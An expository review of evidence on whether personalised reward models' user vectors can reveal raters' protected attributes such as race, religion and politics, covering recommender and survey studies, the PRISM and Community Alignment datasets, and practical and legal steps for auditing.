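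The headline results were AUCs (areas under the curve) of 95% for distinguishing African Americans from white Americans, 93% for gender, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 82% for Christians and Muslims. An AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, whatever the groups' sizes. People often misread these figures as the share of users classified correctly.

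The difference matters most for small groups. Among the users whose religion was known, 90% were Christian and 10% were Muslim. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve of the same width in each group, then with an AUC of 82%, about 41% of the users in the top-scoring tenth would be Muslim. That is about four times the base rate and a serious exposure for the people concerned, but most of the users in that tenth would still be Christian.

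Few of the predictions depended on pages that explicitly revealed the attribute. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the classifier relied on popular pages that were each only weakly informative, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. It still reached an AUC of 88% for men. A preference model could similarly infer religion or political views from the many weak signals that would remain after a developer removed every explicitly religious or political prompt from its dataset.

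Kosinski and colleagues assigned the race labels to 7,000 users by looking at profile pictures, so the 95% figure refers only to race as other people perceived it.

### Film ratings, and questions chosen to reveal an attribute

Ratings can reveal identity too. In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) cite their own earlier finding that film ratings predict a user's gender with about 80% accuracy. But always guessing "man" would already be right 71% of the time in MovieLens, a standard dataset of film ratings, where men outnumber women by 2.5 to 1.

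Bhagat and colleagues then designed a recommender to secretly infer a private attribute. It needs ratings from users who have disclosed the attribute, which it uses to estimate how much each group's ratings of each film differ after allowing for individual taste. It asks each new user for a few ratings, as many services do. After each rating, it updates the probability that the user belongs to each group, then asks about the film whose rating is expected to leave the least uncertainty about the user's group.

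With about 20 films chosen this way, the recommender came reasonably close to classifiers that used a person's entire rating history. A cruder version, which asked first about the films that divided the groups most, did almost as well for gender on MovieLens and for political party on a dataset of television ratings. The recommendations were about as good as those made after randomly chosen questions, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers replayed existing ratings and did not test the method on live users.

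Some reward models, such as that of Shenfeld and colleagues, also select their own questions, but to learn a user's preferences quickly. Bhagat and colleagues tested a loosely similar strategy of asking first about the items with the most varied ratings. On MovieLens and the television data, this strategy revealed the private attribute more slowly than asking about the items that divided the groups most. Active selection therefore isn't necessarily an efficient way to expose a protected attribute, unless someone with labels designs it for that purpose.

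Bhagat and colleagues also compared several classifiers on full rating histories. Their own used only the ratings people gave. Logistic regression treated unrated items as zeros, so it could also learn from which items a person had rated. The AUCs were:

| Data and attribute | Ratings only | Ratings and choice of items |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| MovieLens, age (two groups) | 0.83 | 0.91 |
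| Television shows, party | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Television shows, gender | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Flixster (films), gender | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The gap between the columns is only a rough measure of how much people reveal by choosing which items to rate, because the classifiers also differ in other ways. The gap is smallest for political party in the television data, where people rated shows from a fixed list of 50, and largest on Flixster, where they could choose from nearly 10,000 films. For paid annotators, who compare whatever answers they are assigned, the first column is probably the better guide.

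### What recent user embeddings reveal

Recommender researchers call a user vector a "user embedding". *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which these embeddings leaked private attributes. How much leakage researchers find depends heavily on how they test for it.

In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon (2026) split user embeddings into components without any labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each embedding as a combination of a few components from a large learned set. One language model named each component after comparing users who scored high on it with users who did not. Given a description of an audience, a second language model picked the relevant components, and the researchers ranked users by their scores on these.

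As a check, the researchers searched for 14 groups of MovieLens users defined by age, gender or occupation. The average AUC was 0.58 with one recommender's embeddings and 0.60 with another's. Bhagat and colleagues used nearly the same information to reach 0.87 for gender on MovieLens, by training a classifier on labelled users. The comparison isn't exact, since the 14 groups include occupations, which may be harder to predict than gender. Still, an audit based only on component names is likely to underestimate what a trained probe could recover.

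Kozaczuk and colleagues had more success with life events. In a dataset of purchases by 5,027 Americans, their method identified people who had recently become parents or moved home, with an average AUC of about 0.72. Purchases such as nappies make new parents easy to spot. The researchers warn that sensitive traits become easier to infer when embeddings can be searched in plain language.

A user vector can contain information about gender and age that is hard to detect in the recommendations made from it. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) compared how well gender and age could be predicted from MovieLens users' vectors and from the 40 films recommended to each user. The recommender uses an encoder to turn a person's history into a vector, much as variational preference learning does with comparisons. In versions trained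 to hide gender and age, predictions from the vectors still had AUCs of around 0.6, while the AUCs for predictions from the recommendations fell close to 0.5, or chance.

This is experimental evidence that a system can recover an attribute while treating the groups almost alike. The evidence is limited because one of the two methods for analysing the recommendations sometimes missed differences that the other detected. However, on artificial data, the ordinary recommender passed most of the differences between groups on to its recommendations.

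Vassøy and colleagues also explain why some earlier papers reported hiding protected attributes perfectly. Many of those papers tested their models on the same users they had trained on, so a model could learn to hide those users' attributes without being able to hide a new user's. An auditor who wants to know whether a model exposes future users' attributes should therefore test it on people who were not in the training data.

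Accuracy figures in this literature often need to be compared with the base rate. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 76.4% for predicting gender from MovieLens recommendation lists. About 72% of MovieLens users are men, so this is less than five percentage points better than always guessing "man".

### Ratings of helpfulness on X

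Films and purchases are a long way from chatbot answers. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is closer, because its raters judge whether short texts are helpful. Volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. To decide which notes to publish, X fits a model without any political labels:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

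The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The system publishes a note only if its general helpfulness is high enough after the model accounts for viewpoint. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) describes quality as "what persists after accounting for ideological alignment."

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted this model on 212.9 million ratings by 1.07 million raters, giving each rater and note two viewpoint numbers instead of one. They found that the first number separated left from right. They interpreted the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second number improved predictions of held-out ratings, while adding a third improved them little.

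Raters on Community Notes do not state their party, so evidence that the first axis is political has to come from elsewhere. In a 2026 study cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the single viewpoint number X assigns each rater with external measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it aligned with left and right. This makes the political interpretation credible but does not establish how accurately one rater's number would predict that person's politics.

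The viewpoint numbers also seem to describe people and not just topics. Andreou and Sirivianos left out notes on COVID and Ukraine when they learned a second number for each rater, and that number still helped predict how the same raters judged those notes. If user vectors in a reward model behave similarly, vectors learned from one kind of conversation could predict a person's choices in another.

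### How far this carries over to reward models

Reward models with several components can place people who choose alike close together without any labels, in almost the same way as matrix factorisation. But the strength of the association with protected attributes doesn't carry over from surveys and recommender systems, because the choices are so different. Survey questions are often directly about politics, and some of the questions that most divided Li and colleagues' clusters were about guns, immigration and race. A Facebook Like is often a public statement of identity. Most comparisons of AI responses are about quality and style, and when raters disagree, their disagreements are often about length or complexity.

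Each comparison also carries less information than a Like. Choosing between two answers gives at most one bit, whereas a Like would give nearly 16 bits if all 55,814 pages were equally popular. The real figure is lower because some pages are much more popular than others. Kosinski and colleagues had an average of 170 Likes per person. Even with direct survey questions, it takes many answers to learn someone's views. For people who were not in Li and colleagues' training data, a language model predicted 40% of answers correctly after seeing one answer, 53% after 20 and 58% after 100.

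Unlike annotators who are assigned prompts, ordinary chatbot users also decide what to talk about. If the user vector depends on their prompts as well as their choices, recovery of protected attributes could come closer to the levels found for Likes.

Community Notes asks raters only whether a note is helpful, yet their judgements divide them along political lines, probably because so many of the notes concern contested claims. The wording of a question is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the answers will reflect raters' politics. A model would have little opportunity to learn the same division from comparisons about code and holiday plans, even if the raters disagreed just as strongly about politics. An auditor should find out early what share of the comparisons concern contested topics, and how many of these each rater judged.

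## Evidence from feedback on AI responses

Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, link people's choices between chatbot answers to demographic information about them. An auditor could use these datasets to test directly whether user vectors reveal a protected attribute. So far, researchers have mostly asked instead whether user vectors can capture individual preferences at all.

### Who took part and what they compared

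Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants came from 75 countries, and the American and British samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants wrote their own prompts, and most held six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each turn. Researchers can turn the scores into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the chosen one.

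PRISM records each participant's age, gender, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, country, ethnicity and religion, but not political affiliation. The topics participants raised also carry some information about these traits. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some groups raised certain topics more often than other groups did, even after accounting for other traits. People from varied backgrounds contributed to every topic, so the prompts are at most a weak proxy for these traits.

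*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset built at Meta with 3,603 paid annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose the best of four answers to prompts that either they or the researchers had written. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, so a model has more data on each person. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), Community Alignment records fewer personal attributes than PRISM but includes political stance.

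The datasets also differ in the answers people could choose from. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary chatbots give such similar answers that people with different values often have nothing to disagree about. In their example, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers are secular, people's choices can't reveal which kind they prefer.

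To test the argument, the researchers had a language model relabel PRISM's comparisons, always choosing the answer closer to a given set of values, such as traditional ones. Fine-tuning on these labels barely changed a model's behaviour, because PRISM's answers seldom differed in the values they expressed. When the researchers replaced those answers with ones written to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time, up from close to half.

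A reward model trained on PRISM might therefore show no religious pattern simply because religious raters had no distinctive answers to choose from. Such a pattern is more likely to appear with Community Alignment, because most of its opening answers came from a model instructed to represent diverse values.

Auditors should also check whether results "on PRISM" use choices made by PRISM's raters. For one of their experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues took 1,500 PRISM profiles and had GPT-4o choose between answers as if it were the people described. The profiles included demographic traits, so anyone who found those traits in the resulting user vectors might only be recovering what the researchers had put into the prompts.

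### Splitting the user vector

In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues used both datasets to test whether user vectors add anything to a reward model's predictions. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

r(i, A) = e(A) · V · (w̄ + δ(i))

Here r(i, A) is the score of answer A for rater i, and e(A) is a list of 4,096 internal numbers that an existing reward model computes for the prompt and answer. V contains the components, each of which turns those numbers into a score. The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ(i) is how rater i's weights differ from them. A rater's weights can be negative, unlike in LoRe, so one rater can reward exactly what another penalises.

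Setting every δ(i) to zero leaves an ordinary reward model with one scoring function, which serves as a baseline for testing the personal part. If the full model predicts held-out choices no better than this baseline, the personal part has learned nothing useful about people's preferences.

The researchers fitted the model to 1,029 PRISM raters, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each, and to 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the personal part of the model changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. On PRISM, a rater's own scoring function predicted that rater's choices about as well as a function fitted to someone else.

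The training penalty on large personal weights might have suppressed real differences, but removing it did not help. Restricting the analysis to raters with at least 200 comparisons did not help either. The researchers also kept the shared parts fixed and fitted personal weights for 60 new raters. After five comparisons, these weights made predictions 1.2 percentage points worse than the shared weights alone, and after 50 they still did not improve them.

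A result like this could also mean that the method cannot detect personal preferences, so the researchers tested it on 60 simulated raters with different tastes who all judged the same answers. A simulated rater's own scoring function beat another rater's by 40 percentage points in held-out accuracy.

A second control is more relevant to protected attributes. The researchers kept PRISM's real answers and about 15 comparisons per rater, but divided the raters into two hidden groups and altered the data so that the groups had opposite preferences. In one version, one group preferred confident answers and the other disliked them. Held-out accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, and the fitted scoring functions indicated the correct group for about 99% of raters. A single scoring function for all raters reached an accuracy of only 0.57.

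This kind of model can sort people into hidden groups from a handful of choices, without labels, if the groups disagree strongly and consistently enough. However, the planted disagreement was large. Even at its weaker setting, it was half the size of the typical difference between two answers, measured in the reward model's internal numbers. Real religious or ethnic groups probably differ much less in what they want from a chatbot.

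### LoRe's memorised choices

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe on the same Community Alignment data. LoRe overfitted to its raters' training choices, with an accuracy of 0.995 on the training comparisons but only 0.61 on the held-out ones. The existing reward model scored 0.64 on the held-out data with no further training, and Reward Basis Decomposition scored 0.67, after 0.725 in training.

LoRe's developers had published much higher accuracies. Eldagla and colleagues traced the discrepancy to an error in the released code, which formatted each chosen answer as normal text but each rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer from its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, so its reported advantage over earlier methods is unreliable. Near-perfect accuracy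 in a personalised reward model gives auditors reason to suspect a similar fault.

### What the null result leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether user vectors predict choices, not whether they predict religion, ethnicity or any other demographic attribute. If the personal weights were pure noise, they would predict neither, so the null result makes recovering demographic attributes from these models less likely but does not rule it out.

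The controls show that the method can find strong signals, but the researchers acknowledge that preferences in real data may be weaker or take a different form. Even with simulated raters, whom the researchers had given distinct tastes, the method matched only about half to their own tastes rather than someone else's. All the experiments relied on the internal numbers of one reward model. If those numbers barely change when an answer sounds religious, no choice of weights can express a preference for religious answers.

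There may also be less data than it seems. Choosing one of four answers can produce three comparisons, one between the chosen answer and each of the others. A Community Alignment rater with 225 comparisons may therefore have made only about 75 choices.

A user vector that has memorised its training data might still reveal something about the rater, even if it is useless for predicting new choices, though this is an inference rather than a finding. Suppose a rater picked the faith-based answer in ten training comparisons. A model that reproduces all ten choices has to store them somewhere, and some of that information may end up in the rater's vector. A probe could use it to predict the rater's religion, even if it doesn't help predict their next choice, which could be about a holiday or a spreadsheet.

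On the other hand, most of the memorised information may be in the shared components. A LoRe vector in these experiments had at most 20 numbers, while each component had 4,096. With a single component, LoRe predicted held-out choices almost as well as the existing reward model, so the overfitting grew as the researchers added components. Training a probe on the vectors would show how much they reveal, and poor held-out accuracy is not a good reason to skip that test.

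### Differences between groups

Feedback differs between demographic groups on average. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) studied judgements about content moderation, a related task that does not involve chatbots' answers. They showed 1,000 American crowdworkers pairs of often toxic comments that were similar except for the group they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other.

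The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.85 times as high for annotators aged 38 or over as for younger ones. The odds ratio was 0.81 for political independents compared with Democrats, and 0.79 for people with a high school education compared with those with at least a bachelor's degree. Gender made almost no difference. The researchers also found no significant differences in personal opinion between white and non-white annotators, or between Republicans and Democrats.

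These effects are statistically clear but small. If younger annotators accept different treatment 30% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.85 implies that older annotators accept it about 27% of the time. Each annotator judged 20 pairs. If those judgments were independent, someone could use all 20 to guess the annotator's age group correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Lerner and colleagues also trained separate models on each group's judgements. A model trained on one group's judgements usually predicted that group no better than models trained on other groups did. Some groups, such as people aged 38 or over, were easier to predict whichever group's data the model was trained on. An auditor who finds that a component predicts older raters well should therefore check how well the other components predict them before calling it the older raters' component.

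Attributes can also matter in combination. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports how often people in the United States and Britain declared a tie when comparing AI models. In both countries, some combinations of politics and ethnicity had tie rates that the separate effects of politics and ethnicity did not predict. An audit that checks one attribute at a time could miss this pattern, as could a reward model trained on data that exclude ties.

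Group differences can also appear in the scores of reward models that have no user vectors. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven public reward models on questions from OpinionQA, the American survey dataset in which clusters of opinion partly followed demographic lines. For each question, Elle converted the models' scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models fitted some groups better than others, and the ranking of groups by fit tended to be similar across models, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models best fitted people from the American South with less formal education, and they fitted some religious groups and people with extreme political views poorly.

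Each of the seven models has a single scoring function, so this result shows that the models' scores resemble some groups' opinions, not that the models recover group identity. The measure may also favour divided groups over groups that mostly agree, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces nearly equal percentages, as a divided group does. That could account for part of the poor fit with people at the political extremes.

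### Politically sorted feedback

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) used synthetic users to test whether training on feedback from groups that differ only slightly can still make models behave differently. They trained one copy of a language model on feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another copy on the reverse. The simulated users' preferences followed the answers of real Democrats and Republicans in OpinionQA, but no real person rated a response.

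The researchers then asked both copies of each model 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of a small Qwen model answered 41% of the questions differently, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In all five training runs for each model, the copy trained mostly by Democrats gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. Some of the divergence could be random, because the researchers did not compare copies trained by the same audience, but chance does not explain the consistent direction.

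When the researchers left one policy area at a time out of the training feedback, the Qwen copies still gave different answers to about 40% of the questions in that area. Political preferences learned from a few topics can therefore affect a model's answers on others, although this happened less consistently with the other two models.

The researchers had already separated the audiences, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model would identify political groups by itself. In a single run with an even smaller model, the rate of disagreement between the two copies fell from 32% when they learned from separate audiences to 4% when both learned from the whole population's mixed feedback.

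Users may sort themselves by politics even when the data has no identity labels. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with human participants in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If a company trained a separate component for each of its products, a user's choice of product could act as a proxy for their politics. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer divided the training data, as well as what the algorithm did with it.

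### Knowing the rater and knowing the group

If protected attributes strongly shaped people's feedback, giving a model a rater's attributes should help it predict that person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Only the safety ratings concerned conversations with an AI system, but the models had the same structure as many reward models.

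Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Giving it an ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID brought no substantial further gain. The attributes helped mainly with annotators who had a unique combination of them. The model therefore seems to have used the combination as another kind of ID, and to have learned little about how groups such as older women rate texts.

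Orlikowski's earlier experiment on toxicity ratings did not settle whether demographic information was uninformative or only redundant once the model could identify the annotator. The new study tested this by using models to predict ratings by annotators who were absent from the training data. These annotators' ID numbers were useless for prediction, so the demographic information could not be redundant, but it still hardly improved the predictions. In these datasets, demographics are therefore of little use in predicting how someone will rate a given text.

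Not all studies agree. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of hate speech ratings in which demographics improved predictions and annotator IDs made them worse. Attributes probably matter more when the texts are about the raters' own group.

These experiments also differ from an audit because they predict one rating from a person's attributes, while an audit predicts an attribute from all of a person's choices, where weak signals can add up. The results suggest that accurately predicting an attribute from a short history of choices is unlikely, but they provide little evidence about long histories.

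Two studies of PRISM's own participants had similar findings. One of them, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 29,347 first-turn ratings by 1,396 participants. A model with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of held-out pairs of answers correctly. Adding demographics and experience with AI reduced this by 0.55 percentage points. Adding personal weights from a participant's other conversations left it essentially unchanged, and the best of the twelve kinds of personal information tested added 0.13 points. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one that used no personal information added 1.11 points.

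Chen and colleagues nevertheless found real differences between people. Length influenced ratings most, even though PRISM's chatbots had instructions to keep their answers to about 50 words. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants, so some people cared about length a great deal and others hardly at all. But when the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations showed that a correlation about this low is expected even when stable differences exist, if each person has held only six conversations.

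Too little data may therefore explain why the personal weights did not help on PRISM. It is a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment, where the weights did not help even for raters with over 200 comparisons.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot had used each participant's old ratings to learn a user vector, which was a set of weights on shared components. Although this chatbot was a language model rather than a reward model, it had the kind of user vector an auditor would want to examine.

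After one response from each chatbot, participants preferred the personalised one 31.8% of the time, one trained on everybody's ratings 28.5%, and an untuned one 22.0%. The small advantage of personalisation over shared training was borderline statistically significant. After longer conversations, participants rated the personalised chatbot 1.5 points higher out of 100. The user vectors may therefore have contained some lasting information about people's tastes, but the researchers didn't test whether the vectors predicted ethnicity or religion.

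### Raters who contradict themselves

People's inconsistent feedback is part of the difficulty. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant wrote "Hello" on three occasions, received the same greeting each time, and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

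Inconsistency is also common on more serious questions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful requests, annotators rated pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. About 17% of these pairs received scores more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

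Returning PRISM participants were inconsistent even within a single session. Kirk and colleagues asked them to score and rank the four chatbots, and the highest-scoring chatbot was ranked first in only 69% of cases.

Noise of this kind makes user vectors less accurate and protected attributes harder to recover. It would create a false association with a protected attribute only if some groups were more inconsistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, ideology and personality explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent PluriHarms annotators were. But inconsistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. A component that seems to represent permissive values could therefore partly represent careless rating.

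### Why group averages can differ when individuals are hard to classify

Noise affects averages and individuals differently. Suppose two groups of equal size differ in how much they like long answers, and the gap between their averages is half the standard deviation within each group. If preferences in each group follow a bell curve, someone who knew a person's exact preference could guess their group correctly about 60% of the time.

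A user vector contains only an estimate of that preference. The correlation of 0.02 between half-histories in PRISM implies that only about 4% of the variation in estimates from full histories reflects real differences between people. The rest is noise, which widens the spread of the estimates about fivefold and shrinks the gap between the groups to a tenth of a standard deviation. Guessing a person's group from the estimate would then be correct about 52% of the time.

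Individual errors mostly cancel out in the group averages. With 2,000 people in each group, the gap between the averages would be about three times its standard error, and most researchers would correctly report a highly significant group difference. The same data would still be almost useless for inferring any one person's group.

With longer histories, accuracy would rise from 52% toward 60%. If the groups differed by the same gap on four such preferences, all unrelated to each other, knowing all four exactly would identify a person's group 69% of the time.

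### No direct test so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the user vectors of a deployed mixture reward model predict a protected attribute. The studies of PRISM and Community Alignment come closest, but they used research models, and none trained a probe to predict raters' attributes from user vectors.

Someone could fit the user vectors again, attach PRISM's religion and ethnicity labels or Community Alignment's political ones, and train a probe to predict those labels from the vectors. This would cost little. Eldagla and colleagues have released their code, and they report that fitting their model to the 200 Community Alignment raters takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor. All their work on rented graphics processors cost less than $15.

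Even a clear answer from those datasets might not apply to a commercial chatbot. PRISM participants spent an average of just over an hour on the study, while a regular chatbot user might make hundreds of choices over several years, mostly about responses to their own questions.

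## Setting up an audit: the question, the labels and the sample

Before measuring anything, an auditor of a company's model first has to decide what to test, because the model may store a cluster label or a list of numbers for each rater, or nothing about individuals. That choice determines what access the auditor needs and whose attributes someone has to find out.

### What to test

| What the auditor tests | Example of a method that produces it | Access needed |
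|---|---|---|
| Hard cluster | MaxMin-RLHF | One cluster label per rater |
| Membership probabilities | EM-DPO | The table of probabilities, or the components and each rater's choices |
| User vector | LoRe, variational preference learning | The stored vectors, or the model and each rater's choices |
| Prompt-based weights | MiCRo | The network that sets the weights, each person's prompts and any other context it uses |
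| Outputs only | Any deployed chatbot | Ordinary user accounts |

Hard clusters are the easiest to test, since the auditor only has to count how many members of each group are in each cluster. But a cluster label doesn't record how probable the membership is, so raters with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. An auditor should therefore test the most detailed record that the company keeps or could recompute. In variational preference learning, the encoder returns a probability distribution for each person, and the auditor should use its average. A single random draw would add noise and hide part of any association.

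Prompt-based weights describe prompts rather than people. An auditor can average the weights over all of one person's prompts and test whether the average predicts that person's religion, but any predictive power would come from what people asked about, not from what they preferred. If the network also takes in context about the user, the auditor can hold the prompt fixed, vary the context and measure how the weights change.

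An auditor with access only to outputs can give several accounts different rating histories, send them all the same prompts and compare the replies. This can reveal unequal treatment, but it can't show that the user vectors contain no information about protected attributes. In the film recommender that Vassøy and colleagues studied, the vectors held information about gender and age that barely showed in the recommendations.

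Some developers kept no record of which choices came from the same person, so an auditor can't find out what their models reveal about the people whose choices trained them. The auditor can still test the outputs and compare each component's preferences with the opinions of known groups, which tests resemblance. The auditor can also recruit new people, have them make a batch of comparisons, and use the finished components to compute a user vector for each person. That would test what the components could reveal about a future user if someone linked that user's choices.

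### Asking people about themselves

The most direct way to get attribute labels is to ask the raters. For religion and politics, this is usually the only good way, because a person's own answer defines the attribute.

People who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a religious minority and half of everybody else belong to component 1, and the rest belong to component 2. If minority members in component 2 distrust the company and answer half as often, two thirds of the minority volunteers will come from component 1. The audit will then report a false gap of 17 percentage points between the minority and everybody else. Comparing the volunteers' user vectors with those of all raters would show that the sample was skewed, but not which group was responsible.

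An auditor can avoid asking existing raters about their attributes by recruiting a separate panel of people who agree to state theirs. The panel answers the same comparisons as the original raters. If 1,000 people each made 50 comparisons at a minute apiece, the panel would need about 830 hours of paid work. The existing PRISM and Community Alignment datasets could be a cheaper substitute, as long as the developer did not train the model on them.

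Panels tend to understate how well protected attributes can be recovered in a deployed product. A regular user's history may be much longer than 50 comparisons, and panel members who judge assigned prompts reveal nothing through their choice of topic. An auditor can collect histories as long as real ones, but would also need to let panel members write their own prompts.

### Estimating race from surname and address

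Where nobody has recorded race, American health researchers and lending regulators have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates it from census data:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled so that the probabilities for all races sum to one. P(area | race) is the share of all Americans of that race who live in the person's neighbourhood. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

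Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a particular neighbourhood. Learning that someone with that surname lives there raises the odds that they are Black from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%.

BISG can't be used to infer politics or religion, because the American census doesn't ask about them. It also needs real names and home addresses, which a developer may not have for annotators hired through an agency. The people in an audit may also differ from their neighbours. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) describes this problem in a Dutch audit of checks on student grants, where public statistics on ethnicity by postcode covered all residents, not just students with grants.

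Errors in estimated labels can make an association between group and component look stronger or weaker than it is. Errors unrelated to the components make it look weaker. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80% of group X and 30% of an equally large group Y belong to a component, and that 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. The component will appear to contain 70% of group X and 40% of group Y, so the measured gap will be 30 points instead of 50.

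However, BISG's errors depend on where people live rather than being random, and people's preferences may also depend on where they live. Suppose a component contains 70% of people in a city and 30% in its suburbs, whatever their race. The city is 60% Black and 40% white, the suburbs are the reverse, and equal numbers live in each. The component then contains 54% of Black people and 46% of white people, a gap of 8 points. If surnames carry no information and the auditor gives everyone the likelier label, everyone in the city counts as Black and everyone in the suburbs as white, so the measured gap is 70% minus 30%, or 40 points.

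Using the probabilities themselves, and so counting each city resident as 60% Black and 40% white, would give the correct gap of 8 points in this case. But if the component contained 80% of Black people and 30% of white people wherever they lived, the same method would find a gap of only 2 points instead of 50. An auditor can't tell from the estimated labels which case applies, and so should also collect self-reported race from a few hundred of the same people and check how often the estimates are wrong within each component.

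### Keeping the labels away from the developer

People may be more willing to disclose their religion if the company that stores their user vectors never learns it. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with a large European recruitment platform to develop such an arrangement for job applicants. After applying, a candidate goes to a page run by an independent third party, such as a research centre, and can choose to state sensitive attributes there.

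The third party turns each answer into a code and splits the code into two numbers. For example, if the code is 3 and the random mask is 58, the company receives 61 and the third party keeps −58. The third party then deletes the original answer and the mask. Neither number reveals the answer alone, but the two organisations can jointly run software that combines the numbers in encrypted form and releases only totals for each group. Candidates who decline to answer get a dummy code, split in the same way, so the company can't tell who took part.

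For a preference model, the company would supply cluster labels instead of the hiring outcomes that He and colleagues used. The software would return the number of people of each religion in each cluster.

The method seems practical at scale, since the recruitment platform ran a demonstration on about 1.8 million applications in 46 minutes. But its privacy depends on the two organisations following the protocol and never pooling their numbers, and on what the software releases. If the software gave the company the average user vector for each religion, the company could guess any user's religion by checking which average was closest. For user vectors, the company should therefore receive only a measure of how well a probe performed, not the probe itself or the group averages.

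A third party also makes consent more credible. EU data protection authorities doubt that people can consent freely when the organisation asking has power over them, as an employer does. For this reason, He and colleagues keep the employer out of the data collection and ask job candidates for consent only after they have received their results. Paid annotators are in a similar position, so an auditor could ask for their consent after they have been paid and make clear that refusing won't affect future work.

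### Collecting sensitive data to test for sensitive data

Testing whether user vectors reveal religion requires knowing some people's religion. Van Bekkum illustrates this problem with a simplified version of the Dutch student grants case. An agency looks for fraud using students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. To find out whether these act as proxies for ethnicity, the agency has to check whether they predict it, separately and in combination, which requires data on the students' ethnicity. In the real case, the auditors didn't have this data and looked at groups that the law does not protect. Van Bekkum considers this useful only for a first impression.

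The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not special categories, so they are legally easier to audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that political opinions, though a special category, fall outside the EU's non-discrimination directives. An auditor may therefore face strict rules on collecting political labels and find it harder to justify needing them on discrimination grounds.

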